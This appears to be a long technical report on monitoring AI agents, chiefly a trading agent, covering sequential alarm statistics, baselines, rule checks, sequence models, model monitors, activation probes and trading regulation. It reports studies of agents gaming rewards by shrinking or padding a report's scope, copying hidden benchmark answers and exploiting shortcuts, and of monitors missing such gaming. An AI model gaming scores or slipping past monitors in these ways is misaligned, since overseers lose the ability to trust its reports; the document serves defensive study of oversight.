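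To account for this, they record the most suspicious value reached at any step of each successful run in a calibration set, then choose a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. This value is a ratio that compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one. On the same tasks, this method flagged 31 per cent of successful runs and caught 78 per cent of failing ones, against 84 per cent for the raw scores.

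The method never raises an alarm until it has a minimum number of successful runs. With the settings Sadhuka and colleagues used, the formula gives a minimum of 116 runs for a false-alarm target of 5 per cent and 765 for 1 per cent. A target of 40 per cent makes sense only for tasks that often fail and are easy to restart.

### Tests that remain valid when checked continuously

Another solution is to treat the test as a bet. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent raises its risk after at most 8 per cent of losses. Each loss followed by a raise multiplies the gambler's money by 0.20/0.08 = 2.5, and each loss without a raise multiplies it by 0.80/0.92 ≈ 0.87. If the true rate is 8 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 2.5 + 0.92 × 0.87 = 1, so the gambler can't expect to profit.

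Statisticians call the gambler's money an e-process. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches 1/α is at most α. If the monitor raises an alarm at $20, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent, however often anyone checks and whenever they stop. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses this inequality to test AI models.

However, a long normal period uses up the gambler's money. After 1,000 normal decisions, the natural logarithm of the money averages about −55. If the agent then starts raising its risk after 20 per cent of losses, the gambler needs about 800 more decisions to reach $20. This test therefore suits a short session or a small-share release, where the problem would probably be present from the start.

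### A CUSUM on the loss-chasing rate

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this delay by never letting the evidence fall below its starting point. It adds the logarithms of the same multipliers:

S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + w(t))

Here w(t) is ln(0.20/0.08) = 0.916 if the agent raises its risk after a loss and ln(0.80/0.92) = −0.140 if it doesn't.

| Decision after a loss | Raised risk? | Added | Sum |
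|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | −0.140 | 0 |
| 2 | yes | +0.916 | 0.916 |
| 3 | no | −0.140 | 0.776 |
| 4 | no | −0.140 | 0.636 |
| 5 | yes | +0.916 | 1.552 |
| 6 | yes | +0.916 | 2.468 |

Suppose the operator can tolerate one false alarm per 1,000 observations, or about one every three weeks for this agent. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) prove in *E-detectors* that a threshold of ln 1000 = 6.91 gives an average of at least 1,000 observations before a false alarm. Eight raises in a row, starting from zero, would cross it.

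At the harmful rate of 20 per cent, the sum grows on average by 0.2 × 0.916 − 0.8 × 0.140 ≈ 0.071 per observation. It therefore reaches 6.91 after about 6.91/0.071 = 97 observations, or two days. A formula from Shin and colleagues gives an upper bound of about 133 observations on the average delay.

They warn that this threshold can be very conservative, as it is here. If the decisions are independent and the normal rate is exactly 8 per cent, the average gap between false alarms is roughly 27,000 observations, or a year and a half. A threshold of about 3.7 would reduce the gap to roughly 1,000 observations and the delay to about 52, but it depends on both assumptions. The guarantee for 6.91 requires only that the chance of a raise, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds 8 per cent.

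Smaller changes take much longer to detect. With the threshold at 6.91 and the weights chosen for each case, a rise from 8 to 40 per cent takes about 18 observations, and a rise from 8 to 12 per cent takes about 720. If the weights are chosen for 20 per cent but the true rate is below about 13 per cent, the sum falls on average, and only a chance run of raises will trigger the alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026), which uses a CUSUM to decide when an agent should stop reusing stored reasoning, notes that published analyses of badly tuned CUSUMs mostly assume that the sum still rises after the change.

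An operator who is unsure how large the change will be can run several CUSUMs, each tuned to a different size. The monitor averages e^S across them and raises an alarm when the average reaches 1,000. Shin and colleagues show that averaging preserves the guarantee. With three CUSUMs, the monitor raises the alarm at the latest when the one tuned closest to the true change reaches ln 3000 = 8.0. This adds about 15 observations to the delay in detecting a rise to 20 per cent.

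A CUSUM also needs enough observations after the problem starts. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) used one to detect failures within individual runs, adding up how far each step departed from what a model of healthy runs predicted. On an outside collection of 1,882 runs, the alarm caught only 4.8 per cent of failures at a setting meant to flag 5 per cent of healthy runs. Of the failing runs, 61 per cent ended within three steps of the mistake. The alarm caught 50.9 per cent of failures when at least nine steps remained after the mistake.

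### Rare failures and the base-rate problem

A CUSUM over many sessions can show that an agent has changed. To find the individual sessions that went wrong, the operator has to judge each session, which is much harder when failures are rare.

Suppose an operator runs 100,000 sessions a day and 10 of them are bad. A detector that catches 90 per cent of bad sessions finds 9. If it also flags 1 per cent of normal sessions, it produces about 1,000 false alerts. Only 9 of the 1,009 alerts, or 0.9 per cent, are real. Reviewing all the alerts at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about 1 in 11,000 normal sessions.

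In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described this problem in computer intrusion detection. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-alarm rates around 1 in 100, and that few had rates as low as 1 in 1,000.

Combining detectors can reduce false alerts. In the table, each detector catches 90 per cent of bad sessions and flags 1 per cent of normal ones.

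| Rule for sending a session to a reviewer | Bad sessions caught, of 10 | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector flags it | 9.0 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Either of two independent detectors flags it | 9.9 | 1,990 | 0.5% |
| Both of two independent detectors flag it | 8.1 | 10 | 45% |
| Both flag it, and they share 20% of their false alarms | 8.1 | 200 | 3.9% |
| One detector flags it and a second model confirms | 4.9 | 52 | 8.7% |

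Requiring both detectors to fire works well only if their false alarms have different causes. Stake size and turnover, for example, may both rise when the market becomes volatile, so detectors for them will often flag the same harmless sessions. A detector for stake size and one for repeated tool calls are less likely to raise false alarms together.

The last row uses error rates that Dubey measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of agents' runs. It recognised 54.8 per cent of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2 per cent of healthy cases, whereas Dubey had first assumed 90 and 2 per cent. In simulations using the assumed rates, a system that sent only suspicious cases to the judge made 82 per cent as many detections as a judge that read every step. With the measured rates, that fell to 43 per cent.

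The second stage may also discard the failures for which the first stage is most needed. Dubey's judge detected every case of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18 per cent of the cases in which an agent had received corrupted information. The statistical monitor caught all the corrupted-information cases in the same data. If the judge had to confirm every alert, most of those cases would be missed. An operator can reduce the number missed by sending the most extreme first-stage alerts directly to a person.

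*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), a study of malicious computer commands, recommends accepting more false alerts and having analysts sort through them, because lowering the false-alarm rate risks missing real attacks. That is reasonable if there are enough analysts. With 1,009 alerts a day and staff who can read only 50, the operator has to filter or rank the alerts anyway, and it should choose its rules knowing how many bad sessions each one misses.

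### Correlated decisions and many metrics

Correlation between decisions shortens the gap between a CUSUM's false alarms. In an extreme case, a logging fault records every decision twice. Each raise then adds 1.832 to the sum instead of 0.916, and the average gap between false alarms drops from roughly 27,000 recorded observations to about 1,500. Real decisions are less correlated than this, but an agent that has just raised its risk may well do so again because its previous choice is in its history.

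*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each observation given the previous ones, instead of treating observations as independent. For example, the monitor could use one normal rate after a raise and another after any other decision. A simpler approach is to draw whole days at random from the baseline, join them into many artificial months, and choose a threshold that gives a tolerable number of false alarms in those months. Keeping each day intact preserves most of the correlation between observations.

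Monitoring more metrics produces more false alarms. If an operator runs 20 independent CUSUMs and each gives one false alarm per 1,000 observations, together they give one per 50, or about one a day for this agent. Setting each threshold at ln 20,000 = 9.90 restores the overall gap between false alarms to at least 1,000 observations, but it increases the loss-chasing CUSUM's detection delay from 97 to 139 observations. The same calculation applies to monitoring one metric on 20 agents.

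Metrics are also hard to choose for a change nobody expects. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what to look for. Before each new record arrives, the monitor uses earlier records to guess what has changed, then bets on that guess. It compares the new record with a calibration set of normal ones, so bets on a wrong guess should not make money on average. In one version, a language model proposes yes/no questions, such as whether a restaurant review mentions the atmosphere.

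They tried the method on clinical notes that an AI system drafted at the University of California, San Francisco, in the 60 days before and after a known model update. Every version that learned what to look for detected the update faster than the monitors with fixed measures. The update made the notes more concise, and many of the doctors considered it an improvement, so the alarm did not indicate harm.

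### Daily patterns and market regimes

An agent may normally raise its risk after 20 per cent of losses in the first hour of trading and after 6 per cent later in the day. With a single baseline, the operator would get false alarms in the first hour and miss problems later. The operator can instead give each period its own CUSUM weights. If a rate of 40 per cent would be harmful in the first hour, each raise after a loss in that hour adds ln(0.40/0.20) = 0.693 to the sum, and any other decision after a loss subtracts 0.288. The same sum can be used for both periods.

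Changes in the market cause a similar problem but don't follow a timetable. Suppose the agent raises its risk after 4 per cent of losses in calm markets and 20 per cent in volatile ones, and the market was calm for three-quarters of the baseline period, so the baseline average is 8 per cent. If the market then becomes volatile for two weeks, the CUSUM will probably raise an alarm within a few days, although the agent is responding to volatility just as it did before.

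Separate baselines for calm and volatile markets prevent this alarm, but they make the 20 per cent rate count as normal. If that rate is harmful, the operator should change the agent or tighten its limits instead of adjusting the alarm. For market conditions the baseline doesn't cover, the operator can replay the new inputs through the last approved version of the agent. If several agents all cross their thresholds on the same afternoon, a common cause such as the market, a data feed or a provider's model update is more likely than separate faults.

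### New agents and borrowed baselines

A new agent has a short record, so its baseline is uncertain. Suppose it has raised its risk after 16 of 200 losses, or 8 per cent. The standard error is 1.9 percentage points, and the true rate could plausibly be almost 12 per cent. For independent decisions with the threshold at 6.91, these are the approximate gaps between false alarms:

| True normal rate | Average observations between false alarms |
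|---|---|
| 8% | 27,000 |
| 10% | 3,200 |
| 12% | 800 |

At 12 per cent, the gap is shorter than the 1,000 observations the operator wanted. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) states that a model learned from limited data almost never matches the real system exactly, so a monitor that tests for an exact match is nearly certain to raise an alarm eventually. The paper proposes testing against a range of plausible models instead. Here, the operator could treat any rate up to 12 per cent as normal. This restores the guarantee if the true rate is in that range, but the delay in detecting a 20 per cent rate rises from 97 to about 267 observations. Tight limits on the agent's positions can contain losses until there is enough data to narrow the range.

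Zhou and colleagues found that as few as 30 normal records were enough to control false alarms in their experiments. Their method limits the size of each bet, which reduces the damage from an inaccurate baseline. But at a normal rate of 8 per cent, 30 post-loss decisions would contain only two or three raises, too few to estimate that rate precisely.

Using another agent's record as the baseline is risky too. Dubey built a monitor on healthy runs by one model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to Llama 3.1 8B on matching tasks with the same tools. It flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs, and the chance that it scored a failing run higher than a healthy one was 53 per cent, about as good as guessing. That chance rose to 89 per cent when he rebuilt the baseline from Llama's own runs, so the problem was the mismatched baseline rather than the difficulty of monitoring the task.

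*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* found a similar weakness in alarm rules developed on GPT-4o-mini. Without retuning, a CUSUM caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold on another measure caught 11 with Llama and 16 with Gemma, but also flagged 6 of 12 stable conversations with Llama and 3 of 12 with Gemma. These samples are small and all the models are old, but both studies suggest that an operator should recalibrate its alarms whenever it changes the model.

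### Rolling and frozen baselines

A frozen baseline stays the same until someone replaces it, while a rolling baseline always covers the most recent period, such as the last week or month. AWS recommends rolling baselines because normal behaviour changes as an agent matures, and a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as abnormal. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents. AWS sells the anomaly-detection service it recommends, which updates baselines automatically.

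A rolling baseline can hide a slow deterioration. Suppose the agent's rate of raising risk after losses rises by 1 percentage point a week, from 8 to 20 per cent over twelve weeks. With 336 observations a week, the difference between two consecutive weeks has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so a comparison with the previous week would show a rise of less than half a standard error each time. The final week's rate, however, is about five standard errors above a frozen baseline from the four weeks before the rise began.

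Even a frozen baseline may be collected too late. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, when models worked from their accumulated conversation history, the decline began at the first turn, before the monitor had collected any reference data, so the baseline came from conversations that were already getting worse. An operator can avoid this by taking the baseline from separate sessions whose results someone has checked, and by comparing early turns with early turns.

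Keeping both a rolling and a frozen baseline is safest. The rolling baseline can pick up sudden changes without repeatedly flagging old ones, and the frozen baseline shows how far the agent has moved since its last approval. The operator should replace the frozen baseline only after a reviewer has found the reason for the change and checked the independent outcome. A new model version or an approved strategy may justify a replacement, but staff fatigue from repeated alarms does not.

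Reviewing the alerts also shows whether the threshold is still suitable. If staff label each alert as real or false, the operator can calculate what share were real. If they also label the log's random sample of sessions that raised no alert, the operator can estimate how many failures the monitor missed.

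## Checking individual traces with rules and models

An alarm on a trading agent's overall behaviour triggers only after many decisions. The CUSUM for loss chasing also counts every increase in risk after a loss equally, whether the agent added a dollar or staked the whole account. Checking individual traces can catch a single dangerous order, sometimes before the broker receives it. It also shows a reviewer which session went wrong and at which step.

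An operator can check individual traces with written rules, statistical models of action sequences, model monitors (other AI models that read traces and score them for problems), or readings of the agent's internal activity. These checks are run on every session separately, so they are subject to the base-rate problem.

### Written rules

In runtime verification, a program checks events as they arrive against a written rule that every trace must satisfy. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) presents this as a complement to proving a system correct before release, because such proofs usually need a complete and accurate model of the system.

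Rules can cover order and timing as well as single events. Suppose a trading agent must place a stop-loss within three steps of opening a position. When a position opens, the program starts a countdown from three. It cancels the countdown if the stop-loss appears, and reports a violation if the countdown reaches zero. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of countdown for traffic laws, such as one that requires a car to move off within ten seconds of the light turning green.

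A rule can test only what the log records. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) uses rules to detect agents that game the score of a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The rules track what the agent could read or change, what it submitted, and how the system computed the score. Human reviewers labelled 456 runs from a set of more than 31,000 public runs. With evidence from the host system, the method was 96 per cent accurate at separating runs that used a loophole from runs where one was merely available. A detector that read only the transcript was 36 per cent accurate.

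Gaming occurred in 69 per cent of the labelled runs, so the method may have raised many false alarms despite the 96 per cent figure. If that figure covers all 456 runs and every error was a false alarm, the method flagged about 13 per cent of the honest runs.

Rules of this kind also can't interpret an action's meaning. One benchmark task required agents to work out which telecom records belonged together. In one run, an agent built a working method from the supplied files, while in another, an agent found the hidden answers in a public repository and copied them into the required format. Both submitted a valid file by the permitted route and earned the full reward. Zheng and colleagues give a model monitor only the relevant evidence in such cases, and its verdict can't change the recorded events. A trading firm would face the same difficulty if an agent bought shares after reading a confidential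 email. The order would look like one based on public news, and a rule could catch it only if someone had marked the email as off limits.

### Predicting an unsafe state

Most rules trigger when a breach happens or is about to happen. ProbGuard uses the agent's current situation to estimate how likely a breach is, which can leave time to prevent it.

To use ProbGuard, someone first defines the unsafe state and chooses yes-or-no facts that describe the situation. In Wang and colleagues' household example, an agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The facts are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes have passed. Each possible combination of these facts is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often one state follows another in recorded sessions. For example, the agent turned on the stove in 31 of 184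 steps that began in the kitchen with the stove off, a probability of 16.85 per cent. These probabilities form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one.

The same method works for a trading agent. Suppose each session moves between normal trading (N) and riskier trading after a loss (R), and ends in a breach of the daily loss limit (B) or a safe close (C).

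| Current state | Chance of N next | Chance of R next | Chance of B next | Chance of C next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

Let b(N) and b(R) be the chances of eventually reaching a breach from each state. Then

b(N) = 0.7 b(N) + 0.1 b(R)

b(R) = 0.5 b(N) + 0.3 b(R) + 0.2

The solution is b(N) = 0.125 and b(R) = 0.375, so the chance of staying safe is 87.5 per cent in normal trading and 62.5 per cent at raised risk. A monitor that intervenes when this chance is below 70 per cent would act as soon as the agent raised its risk. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would also interrupt normal trading. In practice, ProbGuard adds one to the count of every valid transition so that valid moves it hasn't yet observed don't get a probability of zero.

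Wang and colleagues tested the method on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, now an old model. When the monitor intervened, it either stopped the agent or reprompted it by adding a warning to its instructions. The last column of the table shows the unsafe rate divided by the completion rate.

| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed | Unsafe cases per 100 completed tasks |
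|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | 68 |
| Stop | 30% | 29.17% | 48.96% | 60 |
| Stop | 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% | 52 |
| Stop | 70% | 5.20% | 20.31% | 26 |
| Stop | 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% | 25 |
| Reprompt | 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% | 29 |

Reprompting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent and preserved 80 per cent of completed tasks. Stopping it at the same threshold reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 per cent but also reduced completed tasks by 82 per cent. Relative to the work completed, the two methods were almost equally safe, so most of the extra safety from stopping came from the agent completing fewer tasks.

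A second test used driving software in a simulator. With a threshold of 30 per cent, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of all seven violations 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. Each check took about 0.1 seconds, so the latest warning would have come too late. At 70 per cent, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor flagged every safe drive.

The probabilities are rough because Wang and colleagues learned each chain from only 30 traces. The household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 traces to guarantee an error of at most 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Even then, the guarantee holds only if the states capture everything relevant. If a trading agent starts chasing losses only after its third loss in a row, the chain above will give the wrong probabilities, because state R doesn't record how many losses came before.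 The operator can add more facts to the states, but ten yes-or-no facts allow up to 1,024 states.

### Learning what a normal sequence looks like

If nobody can define the unsafe state in advance, a model can learn from normal sessions and flag those that differ. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) does this with the tool calls in a gateway's log. One test agent looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then consults the recommended hospital departments. TraceAegis learns this order and splits a visit to two departments into two sequences, because either department may come first. A language model then summarises when each sequence is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new trace if it contains an unfamiliar sequence, or a familiar one in the wrong circumstances, such as foot pain leading to the ear, nose and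 throat department.

*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a small neural network. One part learns to match each sequence of steps with its own task and not with other tasks. Another part compresses the sequence into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct it. The network flags sequences that fit their task badly or that it can't reconstruct well.

The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of flagged traces that are abnormal, and recall is the share of abnormal traces that the detector flags. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published figures.

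| | TraceAegis with DeepSeek-V3 | Trajectory Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Normal data | 1,300 traces for each of two agents, clinical and purchasing | 5,752 traces for training and 1,000 for testing |
| Abnormal data | 300 traces for each agent | 836 traces that GPT-5 altered by inserting one to three wrong steps |
| Precision | 0.97 clinical, 0.93 purchasing | 0.94 |
| Recall | 0.96 clinical, 0.93 purchasing | 0.91 |
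| Normal traces flagged | About 3% clinical, 7% purchasing | About 5% |

DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis had a recall of only 0.78 on the clinical traces and 0.76 on the purchasing traces. Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis in a technology company's internal security exercise, where it found 132 of 140 planted sequence anomalies. In one, the attacker made the agent write its report before checking the code.

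Trajectory Guard's advantage is speed. It took 32 milliseconds per trace on a graphics processor, while commercial language models used as judges took 557 to 735 milliseconds. Gemini 1.5 Flash was slightly more accurate on the altered traces, with precision of 0.93 and recall of 0.98, but it took 603 milliseconds. Trajectory Guard also flagged 86 per cent of 3,802 traces from a security benchmark and 92 per cent of 184 failures of multi-agent systems. Neither collection contains normal traces, so these results don't measure how often it raises false alarms.

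Advani acknowledges that using a language model to create the anomalies risks circularity. The F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) also fell with trace length, from 0.96 for traces of two to five steps to 0.87 for those with eleven or more. A trading agent that makes 96 decisions a day will often produce longer traces.

Neither detector was designed to catch compulsive behaviour or reward gaming. An agent that doubles its order after a loss may call the same tools in the same sequence as before, so a sequence model needs the amounts and the account balance as inputs to detect the change. As with any baseline, gaming that was already common in the training traces will count as normal.

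### Telling gaming from honest failure

A model monitor can read a trace without anyone first listing unsafe states or collecting normal sequences. But a useful monitor has to distinguish gaming from ordinary mistakes, because both can raise the reward above the real outcome. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tested whether model monitors can do this.

In the task, an agent had to reconcile four orders with their delivery records and submit a report. Its visible score was the share of orders in the report's scope that it marked complete. The agent could raise this score without doing the work by removing unfinished orders from the scope or by marking orders complete without valid evidence. A hidden check counted the required orders with correct entries.

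The table gives three scripted examples from a version with six orders.

| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders but made mistakes in three | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Reconciled three orders and marked all six complete | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Reconciled three orders and removed the other three from the scope | 100% | 50% | 50% |

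The gap between score and progress is the same in every example, so it can't identify the gaming. To label each episode, Kezendirane replayed the recorded actions in a fresh simulator and checked whether any of them used a loophole. The program then repaired the final state, for instance by putting removed orders back into the scope, and recalculated the score. If the score fell, the gaming had raised it. These labels describe what the agent did but don't show whether it took a shortcut deliberately or out of confusion.

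The main test used 60 episodes from an agent based on Llama 3.1 8B. They contained 14 gaming attempts, 12 of which raised the score, along with 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. Kezendirane excluded the other two episodes because they contained only an unsuccessful attempt at another kind of gaming. The monitors read a log written by the simulator, so the agent couldn't alter it.

The study's main measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots gaming caught against false alarms. It equals the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen gaming attempt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest failure, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The comparison used only the 29 honest failures whose visible score exceeded their true progress. One prompt defined gaming by its effect on the score, while the other named the two loopholes and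 asked the monitor to complete a checklist.

| Checker | Gaming attempts caught, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, defined by effect | 4 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, two named loopholes | 13 | 20 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, defined by effect | 9 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two named loopholes | 6 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Two written rules | 14 | 1 | 0.98 |

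Before the study, Kezendirane chose the definition by effect as the primary test for both models. A monitor passed if its AUC was at least 0.70 and it flagged no more than 20 per cent of honest failures. The small monitor failed with an AUC of 0.64, and changing its prompt reduced missed gaming only by increasing false alarms. The stronger monitor passed with an AUC of 0.80. It had also completed 9 of 10 ordinary tasks as an agent, compared with 2 of 10 for the small model.

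These estimates are uncertain because there were only 14 gaming attempts. The 95 per cent interval is 0.53 to 0.77 for the small monitor and 0.66 to 0.93 for the stronger one, so the two overlap. The result supports trying a better model before spending weeks on a small model's prompt, but it comes from a single artificial task.

The rules use the same definitions of loophole use as the labels, so their score of 14 out of 14 mainly shows that the log contained the facts needed to apply those definitions. Still, a firm that knows its own loopholes can write rules in this way, and a two-rule check takes almost no compute.

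Giving the monitors more evidence didn't always improve their results. The results above come from monitors that received the full log and a computed list of changes to the scope and completion marks. Without that list, the small monitor with the named-loophole prompt caught 10 attempts instead of 13, but flagged 10 honest failures instead of 20. The stronger monitor caught more attempts without the list under both prompts.

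Kezendirane ran a second agent study with 300 episodes to learn more about false alarms. The study produced only four gaming attempts, too few for a useful AUC. With the named-loophole prompt and the list of changes, the small monitor flagged 48 per cent of honest failures and 35 per cent of honest successes. Nearly all the failures had a visible score below their true progress, so inflated scores can't explain the false alarms.

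### An unfamiliar kind of gaming

Neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned padding the scope, in which the agent adds extra orders and completes them to raise the fraction marked complete. For example, an agent that has completed two of four required orders scores 50 per cent. If it then adds and completes two extra orders, its score rises to 67 per cent (four of six), although it has made no progress on the required work.

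The stronger monitor flagged none of 5 scripted examples. Kezendirane repeated the test with 25 new ones, and the monitor again flagged none with any prompt, even the one that defined gaming by its effect on the score. The monitor's explanations usually mentioned the extra orders, but it treated the episodes as incomplete work.

Given the full log without the list of changes, the small monitor flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures with the same number of unfinished orders. But every explanation wrongly described the agent as having removed required orders from the scope, so a reviewer who trusted it would have looked for an action that never happened. When the monitor was also given the list, it flagged 15 of the 25 honest failures.

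All the padding examples came from one scripted policy, so these results don't give a general detection rate for new kinds of gaming. They show that a monitor can perform well on known gaming and still miss a simple variation. Kezendirane suggests asking the monitor to recalculate the score without the suspicious action, but hasn't tested this. If the reward comes from a known formula, an operator could do that calculation in ordinary code. For a trading agent rewarded for its percentage of winning trades, the code could remove tiny trades and check whether the percentage falls sharply.

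Dangerous actions are also harder to catch in long sessions. Kezendirane cites a study in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity. The episodes in the gaming study were short, with at most 30 actions each.

### Reading the agent's internal activations

Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes as it processes text. In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) studied whether these numbers can be used to predict reward hacking before an agent acts. They trained versions of three language models on harmless examples, reward-hacking examples or a mixture. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the activations of the harmless and reward-hacking versions, and used it to give each piece of text a signal between 0 and 1.

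The agents played a text-based household game to which Wilhelm and Kao had added shortcuts, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task was complete. The results were clearest for Qwen, where an operator who ranked the agents by signal alone would have chosen the wrong one to investigate first. The version trained only on reward-hacking examples had the highest average signal, 0.97, but exploited the shortcuts in only 1.9 per cent of steps. One trained on a mixture had a lower signal, 0.89, and exploited them in 45 per cent. Another mixture had a lower signal than the harmless version, 0.28 compared with 0.50, but a higher exploitation rate, 4.9 per cent compared with 0.3 per cent.

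Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high signal as a tendency that becomes an action only when the environment offers something to exploit. A trading agent inclined to inflate realised profit can't do so while it holds no positions. The same signal is more worrying when the agent holds one winning and one losing position and can sell the winner and keep the loser. A monitor should therefore record which risky actions are available at each step. But the comparison between versions doesn't isolate the effect of the environment, because every version played a game with shortcuts.

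Wilhelm and Kao's prediction test gives mixed support for adding context. They tried to predict the agent's next action from its activations, its uncertainty about the next piece of text, and its circumstances, such as the previous action and the step number. Using all of these instead of activations alone raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.67 for bad actions of any kind, but changed it only from 0.77 to 0.76 for explicit exploitation of a shortcut.

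Only 184 of the 7,322 steps in this test came before an exploit. If the monitor flagged the 20 per cent of steps with the highest activation-based risk, it would catch 68 per cent of the exploits, but only about 9 per cent of the flagged steps would precede one. Like the internal features in the slot-machine study, the method requires access to the model itself. The evidence was weaker for the other two model families, Llama and Falcon.

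### Choosing a checker

Any of these checkers becomes less useful as a detector if its output becomes part of the agent's reward. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) study this general problem in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

| Need | Suitable checker | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Catch known patterns | Written rules on every attempted action | Misses patterns that nobody has listed |
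| Find new patterns | A capable model monitor, a sequence model and human readers | Each can miss gaming that looks like ordinary work |
| Decide within milliseconds | Rules, a Markov chain with stored probabilities, or a small sequence model | Statistical models need representative traces |
| Work with a small budget | Rules on everything and a model monitor on selected sessions | Most sessions get only the rule check |

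For a trading agent, written rules should come first because the most expensive known failures are easy to define, such as an order above the limit or a position without a stop-loss. If the agent controls a physical or financial process with a clear unsafe state, a Markov chain can add an earlier warning. A sequence model is more useful for agents that follow a regular workflow. Activation readings work best as an additional signal for operators that run their own models.

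Some monitors are too slow for some agents. Ferrando warns that queries to a language model may take longer than a real-time system allows. A half-second delay is acceptable for an agent that trades every fifteen minutes, but not for one that must respond within 50 milliseconds. Using ProbGuard's stored probabilities took 5 to 8 milliseconds in its smallest household models and less than 50 with 32 states. A faster agent can run such a check before each order, and a language model can read the trace afterwards.

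The cost of a model monitor depends on how many sessions it reads. At $0.03 per session, checking 100,000 sessions a day costs $3,000. If 500 of those sessions show a warning sign, checking them and a random 1 per cent of the rest costs about $45. People should read some of the random sessions too, since the stronger monitor in the gaming study repeatedly described the padding without labelling it as gaming.

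## How trading firms and banks are required to monitor automated decisions

Many trading firms already have a legal duty to check every order against written rules, whether a person or a program chose it. In the EU, the main text is the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), which supervisors call RTS 6. It covers investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. In the United States, the main text is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule" (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011). It applies to brokers and dealers that trade directly on an exchange or similar system, or give customers access to one.

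Having a person approve what an agent proposes doesn't take a firm outside the EU rules on algorithmic trading. ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, says in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that trading can count as algorithmic whenever a computer algorithm determines any part of an order other than where to send it, such as its timing, price or quantity. If an agent proposes buying 500 shares and a trader clicks "approve", the agent has still determined the quantity. An agent that only tells a trader about an opportunity falls outside the definition, provided no algorithm then executes the order.

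An investment firm stays fully responsible for trading algorithms supplied by another company, and ESMA expects it to be able to suspend or end the trading without the supplier's consent. If an agent is built on another company's language model, the off switch therefore has to be in the firm's own gateway.

### Limits before an order reaches the market

Before an EU firm deploys a trading algorithm, someone designated by senior management must authorise it. The firm must also limit the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it takes, and the number of trading venues it uses. According to the regulation's preamble, firms should set cautious limits and monitor the algorithm more closely at this stage. This fits the practice of moving an agent from a small account to a large one.

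Article 15 then requires automatic checks on orders:

- Price collars block or cancel orders outside a set price range. With a 3 per cent collar and a reference price of $100, the system would reject a purchase at $104.
- Maximum values and volumes stop unusually large orders. A firm needs both, because 100,000 shares at $0.50 cost only $50,000 but may exceed a normal day's trading in that share.
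- Message limits cap how many times the algorithm can submit, change or cancel orders.
- Execution throttles count how often a strategy has run. After a set number of repetitions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.

The throttle is the most useful of these against an agent stuck in a loop, because it counts repeated orders even when each one is small and correctly priced.

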